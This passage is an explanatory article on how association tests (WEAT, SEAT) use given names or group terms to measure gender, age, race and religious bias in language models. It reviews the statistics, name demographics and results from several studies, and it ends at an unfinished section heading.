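# Given names and group terms as probes of gender and religious bias in language models

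## How association tests use names and group terms

Language models pick up stereotypes from the human writing they learn from. To detect them, an association test measures whether a model links certain ideas more closely to words for one social group than to words for another, such as careers to men and family to women. The tester chooses words to represent each group, and these words are the test's probe. They can be given names, such as John and Amy, which indicate a group only indirectly, through who tends to have them, or group terms, such as *man*, *she* or *Muslim*, which name the group or mark membership openly.

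Names and group terms can produce different results for the same model. Husse and Spitz (2022), in *Mind Your Bias*, ran a career/family test on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. With men's and women's names, the test produced a score of 1.05, on a scale where psychologists conventionally call 0.8 large and 0.2 small. When they replaced the names with words like *man* and *woman* and kept the career and family words the same, the score dropped to 0.18.

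### The human test behind the word lists

Association tests for language models descend from the Implicit Association Test (IAT), a timed sorting task that psychologists introduced in 1998. *Best research practices for using the Implicit Association Test* (Greenwald, Brendl and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard procedure. A person sorts items one at a time by pressing a left or right key. In a gender and career version, male names and career words share one key for some rounds, while female names and family words share the other. In other rounds, male names share a key with family words, and female names with career words. Researchers interpret faster sorting under the first pairing as a stronger link between men and careers. They calculate the score from the difference in response times, without asking people for their opinions.

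Nosek, Banaji and Greenwald (2002), in *Harvesting Implicit Group Attitudes and Beliefs From a Demonstration Web Site*, put simplified IATs online and collected over 600,000 completed tasks between October 1998 and April 2000. Of the two tasks on gender stereotypes, the gender–career task used sixteen given names and the gender–science task used sixteen group terms, but both labelled the categories Male and Female. The psychologists seem to have considered names and group terms interchangeable, since the body of their article illustrates the gender–career task with "boy" and "girl", while the appendix lists only names for that task. The average effect was 0.72 in both tasks.

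The career/family test for language models uses the names from the earlier test. Its group-term version replaces those names with the gender words from the gender–science task and uses the same career and family words.

| Set | Words, in alphabetical order |
|---|---|
| Male names | Bill, Greg, Jeff, John, Kevin, Mike, Paul, Steve |
| Female names | Amy, Ann, Diana, Donna, Joan, Kate, Lisa, Sarah |
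| Male group terms | boy, brother, he, him, his, male, man, son |
| Female group terms | daughter, female, girl, her, hers, she, sister, woman |
| Career words | business, career, corporation, executive, management, office, professional, salary |
| Family words | children, cousins, family, home, marriage, parents, relatives, wedding |

The choice between names and terms has a limited effect on human subjects, because the labels on the screen tell them what to sort by. Someone sorting *Joan* as Male or Female can ignore everything about the name except its gender. Category labels generally influence IAT results more than the items do, according to *Specificity and incremental predictive validity of implicit attitudes*. The items still matter somewhat. On the website, the test of attitudes to age gave an effect of 1.42 with first names and 0.99 with faces, though visitors chose their own tasks,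 so the two samples may have differed. Greenwald and colleagues advise researchers to choose items that differ in only one main feature. If every Asian face in a test is male and every African face is female, people can sort by gender without attending to race.

The test gives a language model no labels and defines "male" and "female" only by the sixteen words, so any other difference between the two lists can affect the score.

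### Word vectors and the association score

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, adapted the IAT for machines with the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which works on word vectors. A word vector is a list of numbers that gives a word's position in a space of many dimensions. Words that appear in similar contexts in the training text get similar positions. Caliskan and colleagues used existing vectors with 300 numbers per word, which the developers of the GloVe method had computed from 840 billion words and other text units gathered from the web.

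Association tests on language models measure the distance between word vectors instead of differences in reaction time. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. If the vector for *Amy* makes a smaller angle with the vector for *wedding* than with the vector for *salary*, its cosine similarity with *wedding* is higher.

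WEAT needs four lists. Two target sets, X and Y, hold the words for the groups under comparison (here, male and female names). Two attribute sets, A and B, hold the words whose link to the groups is in question (career words and family words). Each target word w first receives an association score:

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over all a in A − mean of cos(w, b) over all b in B

Suppose *John* has an average cosine of 0.30 with the eight career words and 0.20 with the eight family words. Its score is the difference, +0.10, which indicates a lean towards career. A name with the two averages reversed would score −0.10.

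The test statistic adds up the scores in each target set and takes the difference:

S(X, Y, A, B) = sum of s(x, A, B) over X − sum of s(y, A, B) over Y

A large positive S means that the X words lean towards A more than the Y words do. How large is large depends on what chance could produce, and WEAT settles this with a permutation test. It pools the target words, divides them into two equal lists in every possible way without regard to gender, and computes S for each division. The p-value is the share of divisions that do at least as well as the real one:

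p = share of equal splits (Xᵢ, Yᵢ) for which S(Xᵢ, Yᵢ, A, B) ≥ S(X, Y, A, B)

A small p means that few arbitrary ways of dividing the words separate them as well as gender does. The formula of Caliskan and colleagues counts only divisions that score strictly higher than the division by gender. Later work adopted a version that counts divisions scoring at least as high, which include the division by gender itself, so p can never be zero.

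The last quantity is the effect size d, the number that most papers report as the bias score:

d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / standard deviation of s over X and Y together

### A worked example

If each of the eight male names scores +0.10 and each of the eight female names scores −0.10, the statistic S is 0.80 − (−0.80) = 1.60, and the two means differ by 0.20. The sixteen scores have a mean of zero and each lies 0.10 from it, so their squared distances add up to 0.16. The unbiased standard deviation, which divides by one less than the number of scores, is the square root of 0.16/15, or about 0.103. So d is 0.20/0.103, or about 1.94.

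No pair of eight-word lists can score higher. Variation among the male names or among the female names increases the standard deviation without moving the means further apart, so d is highest when all scores within each list are equal. For two lists of n words each, the maximum is 2 × √((2n − 1)/2n), which approaches 2 as n increases.

Sixteen names can be split into two lists of eight in 12,870 ways. In the example, only the real split reaches 1.60, so p is 1/12,870, or about 0.00008, the lowest value possible with two lists of eight words.

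The effect size d measures how cleanly the two lists separate relative to their spread, not how far apart they are in absolute terms. If every score in the example shrinks to a hundredth of its size, +0.001 for male names and −0.001 for female names, d is still 1.94. Adding the same amount to every score also leaves d unchanged. If male names score −0.05 and female names −0.25, both groups lean towards family, female names more so, and d is still 1.94.

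On the real GloVe vectors, the career/family test with names gave d = 1.81, close to the maximum. The IAT gave 0.72 in people for the same words. The ratio of these effect sizes doesn't show how much more biased the vectors are than people, because the IAT divides by variation between people, while WEAT divides by variation between words. Caliskan and colleagues warn against interpreting the two numbers the same way.

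They also ran two gender tests with group terms, which gave 1.06 for mathematics against arts and 1.24 for science against arts. The career test's higher score does not show that the career stereotype was the strongest of the three, because that test differs from the other two in both topic and probe. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, call the names in the career test an artifact of replicating the IAT, and a confound. They used group terms instead of names in their own work because one of the tasks they studied contained no names.

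Swapping names for group terms is simple for gender. It was mostly impossible for race in the original WEAT because the GloVe vocabulary covers only single words, and "African American" is two. The racial tests therefore had to rely on names.

### From single words to sentences

Newer encoders, models such as BERT that turn text into vectors, produce a different vector for *Kate* in each sentence where the name appears, rather than keeping one fixed vector for each word. *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (May, Wang and colleagues, 2019) adapts WEAT to such models with the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT). SEAT inserts each word into short template sentences and applies the WEAT formulas to the vectors of the whole sentences.

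May and colleagues insert each name into eight templates, including "This is Adam.", "Adam is here." and "The person's name is Adam." Attribute words go into similar sentences, such as "This is a caress." and "Those are caresses." They chose sentences with little meaning of their own so that the score would reflect what the encoder associates with the inserted word. They later doubted that the templates were as neutral as they had intended. A later variant of the method uses only the inserted word's vector, as the encoder computes it inside the sentence, to reduce the template's influence.

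Using sentences also made it possible to test two-word terms, because an encoder can process "African American" as easily as "Adam". This let May and colleagues build second versions of five WEAT tests, two on race and three on gender, replacing group terms with names or names with group terms. When they compared the two kinds of probe on the same models, tests using names showed significant associations more often.

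### Significant results and large effects

"More often significant" and "larger" are separate claims, and papers on names and group terms make both. A result is significant if its p-value falls below a threshold fixed in advance, 0.01 in the work of May and colleagues. It is large if d is large. The worked example shows how the two come apart. Keep the scores at +0.10 and −0.10, but let some names fall on the unexpected side, the same number in each list:

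| Names on the unexpected side in each list of eight | d | Splits that do at least as well | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.94 | 1 | 0.00008 |
| 1 | 1.45 | 65 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 849 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 3,985 | 0.31 |

With two exceptions in each list, the effect is still large by psychologists' convention but far from statistically significant, because eight words on each side are too few to rule out chance.

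With SEAT, eight names in eight templates make 64 sentences in each list. If a quarter of the sentences in each list fell on the unexpected side, the same proportion as in the third row, d would hardly change (1.00), but p would drop below one in a million. May and colleagues saw this pattern in their results, where template sentences tended to produce more significant associations and bare words tended to produce larger effects.

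One test measured whether men's names lie closer than women's to words for competence, using a simple encoder that averages the GloVe vectors of a sentence. In bland templates, the effect size d was 0.79 and remained significant after correction for the number of tests. In a single sentence frame, "John is an engineer.", d was slightly higher at 0.84 but not significant, with only eight sentences on each side.

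Part of the gain in significance is spurious because the permutation test shuffles the 64 sentences as if they were independent, even though eight of them use the same name, John.

A low p-value from SEAT therefore shows only that these particular sentences differ, not that men's and women's names differ in general.

A result that misses the threshold is even harder to interpret because, as May and colleagues note, both methods can detect the presence of bias but not its absence. The lists may be too short, as in the third row of the table. The words in a list may not form one coherent group in the model's vectors, which scatters their scores and shrinks d. Cosine similarity may also be a poor measure of likeness for the encoder, a possibility May and colleagues raise for the newer models they tested. BERT's 0.18 with group terms is therefore not evidence that the model lacked the career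 stereotype, and its 1.05 with names is a reason to suspect that it had one.

A high score also does not establish that a system built on the model will treat people unequally. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues raised and lowered the bias in hundreds of sets of word vectors, then measured how well systems built on them detected hate speech and worked out whom a pronoun refers to. WEAT scores and unequal performance rose together in a few set-ups, but in most they were unrelated or moved in opposite directions. The experiments covered only fixed word vectors, in English and Spanish.

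## What a given name signals about gender, age and religion

Parents choose names that are common in their country and decade, and often in their religion, so a name signals all three. In the career/family test, *Donna* stands for women, but it is also an American name that was fashionable in the 1950s, while the word *woman* isn't tied to any decade. A test that uses names may therefore measure several things at once. How much this matters depends on how strong the extra signals are and whether language models pick them up.

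### Gender and age in birth records

The strength of a name's gender signal can be measured as the share of babies given the name who were girls. Name Almanac's *Donna*, a page built on US Social Security records, counts 833,874 Americans with that name since 1880, of whom 2,233 were boys, so the female share is 99.7%. For most first names, one sex accounts for at least 95% of bearers, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *List of Top 15 Last Names in the United States Has Changed* (2026). The exceptions among the thousand most common names include Harley, Emerson and Quinn, which the Bureau's *Most Common First Names and Last Names in the 2020 Census* (2026) lists as split nearly evenly between the sexes.

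The proportion of girls to boys given a name varies with time and place. The Social Security Administration's *Top names of the 1950s* lists Dana for 17,106 girls and 15,159 boys, a female share of 53%. *Top names of the 1970s* lists it for 51,361 girls, but it is no longer among the 200 most popular names for boys. At most 11,654 boys were therefore given the name, which puts the female share above 80%. *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024), a review of how language researchers use names, gives the example of Nicola and Andrea, which Italian parents tend to choose for boys and German parents for girls.

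Estimating age takes birth counts for each year and a life table, which shows what share of the people born in a given year are still alive:

living bearers born in year y = babies given the name in year y × share of people born in year y still alive

Doing this for every year gives the ages of everyone who now has the name. Donna peaked in 1959, when 36,468 girls received it, compared with only 98 in 2025. Name Almanac estimates that 584,000 American-born Donnas are alive in 2026, with a median age of 68. Half of them are between 62 and 75, and about two thirds were born between 1946 and 1964.

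Women's names tend to signal age more strongly than men's do. In *How to Tell Someone's Age When All You Know Is Their Name*, Silver and McCann (2014) estimated that the median age of living Mildreds was 78, while the median ages for Madison, Sydney, Alexa and Hailey were between 9 and 12. In a news report on their analysis, *When It Comes To A Person's Age, What's In A Name?*, Dodge explains that women's names follow generational fashions more closely.

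The career/family test has the same imbalance. The table below shows how many babies received each of its names in the 1970s for every 100 who received it in the 1950s. For short forms such as Bill, which parents seldom register, the table uses the full name. Total births fell by about a sixth, so a name given to the same share of babies in both decades would have a value of 83.

| Female name | 1970s births per 100 in the 1950s | Male name | 1970s births per 100 in the 1950s |
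|---|---|---|---|
| Amy | 880 | Kevin | 133 |
| Sarah | 297 | Jeff (Jeffrey) | 110 |
| Lisa | 239 | Mike (Michael) | 84 |
| Kate (Katherine) | 81 | Greg (Gregory) | 65 |
| Diana | 42 | Steve (Steven) | 56 |
| Ann | 37 | Paul | 54 |
| Donna | 18 | John | 50 |
| Joan | 15 at most | Bill (William) | 48 |

No male name lost more than about half its births or gained more than a third. Among the female names, Amy's births grew almost ninefold, while Donna's fell by over four fifths. So the two lists differ in how much they reveal about age as well as in gender, and the female list mixes generations. If a model's vectors reflect this, the female names will scatter more, which reduces the effect size d. The female list's average score could also move, in a direction that cannot be predicted from birth records.

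The lists also differ in register. Five of the eight male names are short forms (Bill, Greg, Jeff, Mike and Steve), but only one of the female names is (Kate), so the men's names may appear in less formal writing. Names can also signal class. Gautam and colleagues note that Germans associate Kevin with lower social class, so a name that looks neutral in an American test could signal class in a German one.

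Birth records are limited as evidence here because they show who has a name, not whom people write about. A few famous people may shape the text about a name more than hundreds of thousands of private individuals who share it. The figures still support Husse and Spitz's complaint that the names in these tests are often old-fashioned and signal gender, age and religion together.

### Religion and ethnicity

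Names can signal religion because many parents follow religious tradition when choosing them. Muslims in many countries name sons after the prophet Muhammad, and Mohamed tops the lists of men's names in both Algeria and Egypt. Popular names among Egypt's Coptic Christians include George, John and Mina. Changing an Egyptian character's name from *Mohamed* to *Mina* therefore changes the character's religion but not their nationality. Replacing *John* with *Mohamed* in an American sentence changes the likely religion, ethnicity and family origin together.

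The name Muhammad also takes different forms in different countries, such as Mehmet in Turkey and Mamadou in West Africa. Even within the US, its spelling is associated with race. The 2020 census counted 46,254 people called Mohamed, of whom 46% were White, 41% Black and 7% Asian or Pacific Islander, according to *How Many People Are Named Mohamed?*. For the 51,757 people called Mohammad, *How Many People Are Named Mohammad?* gives 34% White, under 2% Black and 57% Asian or Pacific Islander. A tester who uses the two spellings interchangeably to signal a Muslim man would therefore change the ethnic signal considerably.

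The census does not record religion, so these tables cannot show how many of the men are Muslim. A tester has to judge that from knowledge of naming customs, which is less exact than the evidence for gender.

Social Security birth counts, the usual source for American names, leave out people born abroad. By Name Almanac's calculation from those counts, the United States should have had 15,989 Mohameds on census day in 2020, about a third of the number the census found. A list drawn from the most popular American baby names will therefore tend to leave out names that immigrants brought with them.

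### Groups in the name vectors

Language models train on text rather than birth records, so these signals matter only if they appear in that text. Swinger, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2018), in *What are the biases in my word embedding?*, tested whether they do without giving their algorithm any information about the people behind the names. They started with first names given to at least 1,000 American babies between 1938 and 2017 and removed those that usually mean something else in print, such as May and Virginia. They then looked up word vectors for the remaining names, which an earlier project had computed from about 100 billion words of Google News.

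A clustering algorithm then sorted the names into twelve groups by position alone. It assigns each name to the nearest of twelve centres, moves each centre to the average position of its names, and repeats until the groups settle. Only afterwards did Swinger and colleagues look up who had the names. Six of the groups were:

| Names from the group | Female | Mean birth year | Largest racial or ethnic groups |
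|---|---|---|---|
| Amanda, Renee, Erika | 98% | 1983 | 89% White |
| Janice, Jeanette, Mattie | 98% | 1968 | 84% White |
| Marquisha, Latisha, Takiyah | 89% | 1978 | 48% Black, 47% White |
| Kamal, Maryam, Rohan | 65% | 1991 | 56% White, 32% Asian |
| Miguel, Violeta, Emilio | 56% | 1986 | 70% Hispanic |
| Keith, Alfred, Stan | 4% | 1976 | 86% White |

The first two rows matter most for a gender test. Both groups are almost entirely female and mostly White, and the main recorded difference between them is fifteen years in age. Swinger and colleagues then used the algorithm to find the three words within each topic most strongly associated with each group of names. For family, these were *herself*, *hers* and *moms* for Amanda's group, and *husband*, *homebound* and *grandkids* for Janice's. For occupations, they were *hostess*, *cheerleader* and *dietitian* for the younger group, and *registered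 nurse*, *homemaker* and *chairwoman* for the older one. A tester who filled the female list with names from Janice's generation could easily get a different career/family score from one who used names from Amanda's, though both would report it as a result about gender.

Religion appeared in the vectors even though the researchers had no data on it. The words associated with Kamal's group included *mosques* and *halal*, those for a group of Israeli names included *rabbis* and *kosher*, and those for Miguel's group included *rosary* and *patron saint*. But Kamal's group contains both Maryam, a common Muslim name, and Rohan, which is common among Hindus, and its other words include *sari*, *rupees* and *cricketer*. The names seem to be grouped by region at least as much as by faith.

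To find out whether the associations matched stereotypes that people recognise, Swinger and colleagues asked American crowd workers to match sets of words to groups of names according to society's stereotypes, not their own opinions. The workers chose from about eight groups on average, and their most common answer agreed with the algorithm 65% of the time. These workers were not typical, because they had first had to place more than half of 36 names in the right groups. Only 37% of candidates did so, which means that many Americans do not infer from these names the associations that the vectors contain.

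The method also missed groups. No cluster of first names corresponded to Asian Americans as a whole, although one appeared when the researchers used surnames. They suggest this may be because Asian American families can keep a Chinese or Japanese surname and choose an English first name. *What's in a Name?* (2019) used first and last names together and reached a compatible result. Its twelve clusters of names from a collection of biographies also divided partly by race and gender, though people's race and gender had to be inferred.

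### Separating the signals in chat models

Word vectors of this kind are now outdated, but newer models respond to the same mixture of signals. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) tried to separate these signals in chat models small enough to run on a user's own hardware. They gave each model two first names and a sentence with a blank, such as "_ is filling out taxes for 2025", and asked which name fitted better.

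The names came from the 500 most popular for each sex among American babies born in the 1980s and in the 2010s. Half of the pairs combined names of the same gender from different decades, for instance a man's name from the 1980s and a man's name from the 2010s. The other half combined a man's name and a woman's name from the same decade. This design separates the effects of gender and decade. Each pair was tested in the same 30 sentences, and the order of the two names was randomised. With 2,000 pairs per model, each model made 60,000 choices.

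The pairing does not control for popularity or race, and names from the two decades can differ in both, so Bhetwal and colleagues used a regression to separate the effects. It uses the differences between the two names in gender, age, popularity and how strongly each is associated with White people to predict whether the model picks the second name. Their abstract mentions six models, but the results cover five, and five matches the total of 300,000 choices. The paper also gives two sizes for the Llama and Gemma models; those below are from its results.

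| Model | Odds of choosing the first name listed | Male | Older | Popular | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 3.5 Mini | 22.1 to 1 | −0.44 | +0.64 | +0.58 | +0.18 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 10.5 to 1 | −0.49 | +0.32 | +0.18 | +0.19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.5 to 1 | −0.25 | −0.07 | +0.03 | −0.06 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.8 to 1 | −0.58 | +0.34 | +0.27 | −0.02 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.3 to 1 | −0.79 | +0.34 | +0.41 | +0.11 |

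The last four columns are in log-odds, where zero means no effect. A positive number means the attribute makes the model more likely to pick a name. Mistral's −0.79 for male names, for example, multiplies the odds by 0.45 for each unit of difference between the two names.

Position had a larger effect than any attribute of the names, so randomising the order was essential. Of the four attributes, gender had the largest effect on average, followed by age, popularity and race. This ranking varied by model, and in Phi, age and popularity both had larger effects than gender. All five models leaned towards female names. Llama leaned slightly towards younger names, and neither Llama nor Gemma favoured names associated with White people, so the coefficients don't support Bhetwal and colleagues' conclusion that every model also favours older and whiter names. The table gives no margins of error,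 so the smallest effects may be noise.

The odds ratios in the paper's text, which reach 3.86 for age and 2.20 for gender, can't be used to compare the importance of the two attributes. The odds ratios for age, popularity and race appear to double the coefficients, whereas those for gender do not. Even the coefficients rank the attributes only roughly, because the paper does not explain what scale it used for popularity or race.

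The choice of sentence changed the result considerably. Models chose female names more often for "_ recently got in a fight with a spouse" than for the average sentence. A sentence about becoming a director in charge of ten teams produced stronger bias than one about friends playing with toys. Bhetwal and colleagues think the sentence amplifies preferences that the models already have.

That is plausible for gender, because the sentences were written to be gender-neutral, but doubtful for age. Some sentences state or imply an age. A person celebrating a 45th birthday in 2026 was born around 1981, so a name from the 1980s is the better guess. Tax returns, retirement savings and 20-year school reunions also suit adults, while starting high school suits someone born in the 2010s. Because more of the sentences are about adults than about children, a model that guesses ages sensibly will appear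 to favour older names. The age effect is therefore good evidence that the models connect names with generations, but weak evidence that they prefer older people.

A forced choice between two names is also far from how people use these models, as Bhetwal and colleagues acknowledge, and all five models date from 2024. Still, the experiment shows that replacing a man's name with a woman's can change several things that a model responds to. Matching the two names by decade removes one of these changes, but the names in the career/family lists are not matched this way.

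### Names as evidence of identity

Gautam and colleagues raise the more basic objection that a name is poor evidence of who a person is. The only way to know how often a guess from a name is wrong is to ask the people concerned. They cite a study by Lockhart and colleagues that compared the output of name-based tools with the self-descriptions of nearly 20,000 people who had written social science articles. The overall error rate ranged from 4.6% to 86%, depending on the tool. Tools that infer race or ethnicity mislabelled people who identified as Filipino, Black, or Middle Eastern and North African 55% to 75% of the time, but mislabelled White, Chinese and Korean people less than 10% of the time.

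Tools that infer gender from names are least accurate for non-binary people, because a tool that offers only "male" and "female" gets almost all of them wrong by design. Such tools often misgender transgender people too. Dropping ambiguous names does not solve the problem, because it removes many of the people whom the tools already misclassify. In one survey that Gautam and colleagues cite, half of the gender-nonconforming people who had changed their name had picked a gender-neutral one.

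This objection applies only partly to bias tests, because they depend on what the model infers from a name, not on whether the inference is true of anyone who has it. If a hiring system marks down applications from people called Donna because it links the name with older women, a thirty-year-old Donna also loses out. Gautam and colleagues distinguish studying names from studying people through their names. They accept research showing that a model associates Marius with being male, but reject conclusions about real people that rest on names alone, such as a count of the women in a research field based on a list of its authors.

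Association tests fall somewhere between these cases. Gautam and colleagues call it "marginally acceptable" to draw conclusions about gender bias from invented people whose names the researcher assumes to be exclusively female. This practice misclassifies no real person, but it reinforces the idea that a name determines someone's gender. The tester also has to check that the model associates the name with the group, which it may not do if the name is rare in the training text.

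The reply also leaves non-binary people out of the test. Adding Quinn or Harley to the lists would not include them, because a name that men and women share equally does not indicate someone who is neither. Swinger and colleagues were unsure how far their name-based method could detect bias against non-binary people. Group terms work better here because a tester can write *non-binary person*.

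## English sentence encoders in 2019: names found bias more often

In the SEAT paper, published in June 2019, May and colleagues claim in one sentence that tests using names detect bias more often than tests using group terms. The main text gives results only for names, and the results for group terms are in a supplement, so the main text does not show how large the difference was or which models produced it.

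### Tests in two versions

Researchers refer to the original association tests of Caliskan and colleagues by number, from 1 to 10. May and colleagues marked their five alternate versions, which use a different probe, with a "b". The "b" version therefore uses group terms in some tests and names in others, depending on which the original used.

| Test | What it compares | Original probe | "b" version |
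|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | European and African Americans; pleasant and unpleasant words | names | group terms |
| 5 | the same, with shorter lists | names | group terms |
| 6 | men and women; career and family | names | group terms |
| 7 | mathematics and arts; men and women | group terms | names |
| 8 | science and arts; men and women | group terms | names |

Tests 7 and 8 also use the words for men and women in a different role, as attribute sets, with academic subjects as the target sets. The score measures whether mathematics words lie closer to the male words than arts words do.

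Later papers that used the tests also kept their numbering. *Evaluating Bias In Dutch Word Embeddings* (2020), for example, translated the templates into Dutch and reported tests 6, 7 and 8 in both versions.

May and colleagues also wrote new tests. One, on the stereotype of the angry Black woman, compares names such as Keisha and Latoya with names such as Emily and Molly, and adjectives such as *loud* and *hostile* with adjectives such as *quiet* and *friendly*. It also has a version that uses group terms instead of names. Two others, on the double bind that women face at work, use only names.

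The code repository of May and colleagues lists 46 tests, counting word and sentence versions separately. Of these, 28 use names, 12 use group terms, and six compare things such as flowers and insects. Twelve of the 28 name tests have a group-term counterpart. May and colleagues do not specify whether "more often" refers to all 28 name tests or only to the 12 with counterparts. Only those 12 isolate the effect of using names instead of group terms, because the other name tests also differ from the group-term tests in topic or word lists.

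### What the seven encoders showed with names

The simplest of the seven encoders, CBoW, averages the GloVe vectors of the words in a sentence. InferSent, GenSen and Google's Universal Sentence Encoder are networks trained to turn a whole sentence into one vector. ELMo, GPT and BERT, which were the newest at the time, are language models that learned by predicting words. All seven are now long out of date. On the career/family test with names, they gave these effect sizes:

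| Encoder | Names alone | Names in sentences |
|---|---|---|
| CBoW | 1.81 | 1.74 |
| InferSent | 1.78 | 1.69 |
| GenSen | 1.84 | 1.63 |
| Universal Sentence Encoder | 0.02 | 0.83 |
| ELMo | −0.45 | −0.38 |
| GPT | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| BERT | 0.21 | 0.08 |

The first three encoders gave significant results in both columns, the Universal Sentence Encoder only in sentences, and the last three in neither. The other name tests in the paper show the same divide. Across all of them, 28 of 36 results were significant for CBoW, InferSent and GenSen, but only 3 of 36 for ELMo, GPT and BERT. If names gave significant results clearly more often than group terms in these tests, the difference must have come mainly from the older kinds of encoder.

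The double-bind tests show how much a name's score can depend on the sentence around it. They adapt an experiment by the psychologist Madeline Heilman and colleagues (2004) on women in jobs that people associate with men. People rated a woman less likable than a similar man when she had clearly succeeded, and less competent when her success was uncertain. May and colleagues put the sixteen career-test names into "[name] is an engineer with superior technical skills." for clear success and "[name] is an engineer." for uncertain success. They compared these sentences with others such as "The engineer is likable." and "The engineer is competent." As controls, they ran the tests with the words alone and with bland templates.

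For BERT, the effect size on the competence test was −0.81 with names alone, 0.39 in bland templates and 1.17 in the engineer sentence. The last was no longer significant after May and colleagues corrected for the number of tests. The only remaining significant double-bind results came from the competence test in bland templates. These encoders linked women's names with incompetence whether or not the sentence mentioned a job, which is a bias but not the double bind that Heilman's group described.

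### How repeated names make small effects significant

In the career/family test, the Universal Sentence Encoder's 0.83 in sentences survived the correction, while GenSen's 1.84 with names alone did not. The reason is the number of items that the permutation test shuffles. If two lists do not really differ, random splits produce values of d that scatter around zero with a standard deviation of √(2/n), where n is the number of items in each list. A result therefore reaches the 0.01 level at roughly

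d = 2.33 × √(2/n)

| Items per list | Example | d needed for p < 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | eight names alone | 1.16 |
| 64 | eight names in eight templates | 0.41 |
| 112 | eight nouns in fourteen templates | 0.31 |
| 256 | 32 names in eight templates | 0.21 |

The reported results fit these thresholds. With eight items on each side, an effect of 1.17 was significant and one of 1.09 was not. With 64 sentences on each side, 0.57 was significant and 0.39 was not.

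The Holm–Bonferroni correction for multiple testing widens the gap. It ranks all the results by p-value and compares the smallest with 0.01 divided by the number of results. With 46 tests and seven encoders there were at least 322 results, so the first threshold was 0.00003 or lower. The threshold rises slightly each time a result passes. But a test of eight names against eight cannot give a p-value below 0.00008, so even a perfect separation would fail unless nearly 200 other results had passed first. Sentence tests could reach 0.00001, the minimum under May and colleagues' sampling procedure.

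Names and group terms may not get the same number of sentences, which would give one probe an advantage. In the paper's examples, each name goes into 8 templates, each adjective into 3, and the noun *caress* into 14 because it also has a plural. The examples include no group terms. In a list that mixes nouns like *man* with pronouns like *he*, the number of sentences probably varies from word to word.

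In *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques*, Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2021) later ran the same tests on several models before and after attempts to remove bias. In test 5, on race, an effect of 0.281 with names was not significant at the 0.01 level, but a smaller effect of 0.258 with group terms was. The group-term version therefore seems to have had more sentences than the name version. That would make significance easier to reach with group terms, so extra sentences cannot explain a lead for names in that test. Tests 7 and 8 don't have this problem, because the permutation test there shuffles sentences about academic subjects, and their number is the same for names and group terms.

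### Similar tests with conflicting results

May and colleagues had doubts about their own method, mainly because tests that should have agreed did not. Tests 7 and 8 both set a scientific field against the arts and have lists of equal length. In their original versions, with group terms in sentences, the p-values were:

| Encoder | Mathematics and arts | Science and arts |
|---|---|---|
| CBoW | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
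| BERT | 0.00001 | 0.14 |
| GenSen | 0.12 | 0.001 |
| GPT | 0.89 | 0.0001 |

A tester who ran only the mathematics test would conclude that BERT had a gender stereotype about academic subjects and would see no sign of one in GPT, whereas the science test alone would suggest a stereotype in GPT and show no sign of one in BERT.

ELMo gave another odd pattern on the three race tests. Tests with longer lists should detect an association more easily, but ELMo's p-values on the sentence versions were 1 and 0.97 for tests 3 and 4, and 0.0001 for test 5, which has the shortest lists. This example is weaker evidence now, because Husse and Spitz later traced the ELMo results to a coding error. The BERT, GenSen and GPT discrepancies don't depend on that error.

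May and colleagues concluded that the words in a list may not represent a single concept to an encoder, and that a result may not extend to other words for the same group. This also limits what they could claim about names and group terms as probes, because they compared only particular lists of each. If sixteen names do not reliably represent men and women in general, they do not reliably represent names in general either, and other lists might have reversed the result.

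*Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings* (2024) went further and called SEAT an ineffective measure of bias in BERT, partly because four of six tests found no significant bias in BERT after debiasing. This is weak evidence against SEAT, since successful debiasing would have the same result. The paper also observed that scores behave erratically when the templates contain more context, which agrees better with the double-bind results.

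### Names become the usual choice

In *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations*, published the same year, Tan and Celis (2019) cited the sentence about names as their reason for preferring names. They built new tests by combining existing lists of names with other attributes, such as occupations. As a result, names were the probe in 25 of their 34 gender tests and 25 of their 31 race tests.

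Tan and Celis also introduced the variant of SEAT that uses only the inserted word's vector. They compared it with the two older methods, the bare word and the whole sentence, on ELMo, GPT, two sizes of BERT and two sizes of GPT-2. On CBoW they could use only the older methods, because its word vectors do not change with the sentence.

The number of significant results again depended on the length of the lists. Tan and Celis found significant results more often for race than for gender, and took this to suggest that racial bias was the more severe problem. But many of their race tests used the 32-name lists from test 3, while most of their gender tests with names used lists of eight. When the names were placed in sentences, a race test of that size needed an effect of about 0.21 to be significant, half of what a gender test with eight names per list needed.

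The significance test is also one-sided, so negative effects could not be significant, and Tan and Celis noted that none of theirs was. In CBoW sentences, for example, women's names lay closer than men's to pleasant words, with an effect of −0.87. An effect of that size in the other direction would have been highly significant.

Tan and Celis printed the results for both probes in their supplement. Gender tests 6, 7 and 8 allow 60 comparisons between a name version and a group-term version on the same model with the same kind of vector. Counting which version gave the higher d, that is, the stronger lean towards the stereotype, gives:

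| Vector | Names higher | Group terms higher | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word alone | 12 | 9 | 0 |
| Whole sentence | 14 | 6 | 1 |
| Word within the sentence | 7 | 11 | 0 |
| Total | 33 | 26 | 1 |

Names scored higher more often when the test used whole sentences, as May and colleagues' test did, but group terms scored higher more often with the new method. Much of the overall lead for names comes from CBoW, where they scored higher in all six comparisons. Without CBoW and the faulty ELMo results, names and group terms each scored higher 22 times, with one tie. This count is crude, because many differences are small and some are between two negative scores, but it gives little support to the idea that names were generally the more sensitive probe for gender bias in BERT and the GPT models.

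The angry Black woman test shows the same pattern. In whole sentences, group terms gave higher scores than names in five of the seven models. For the larger BERT, the score was 0.97 with group terms and 0.00 with names.

### A second check, with significance

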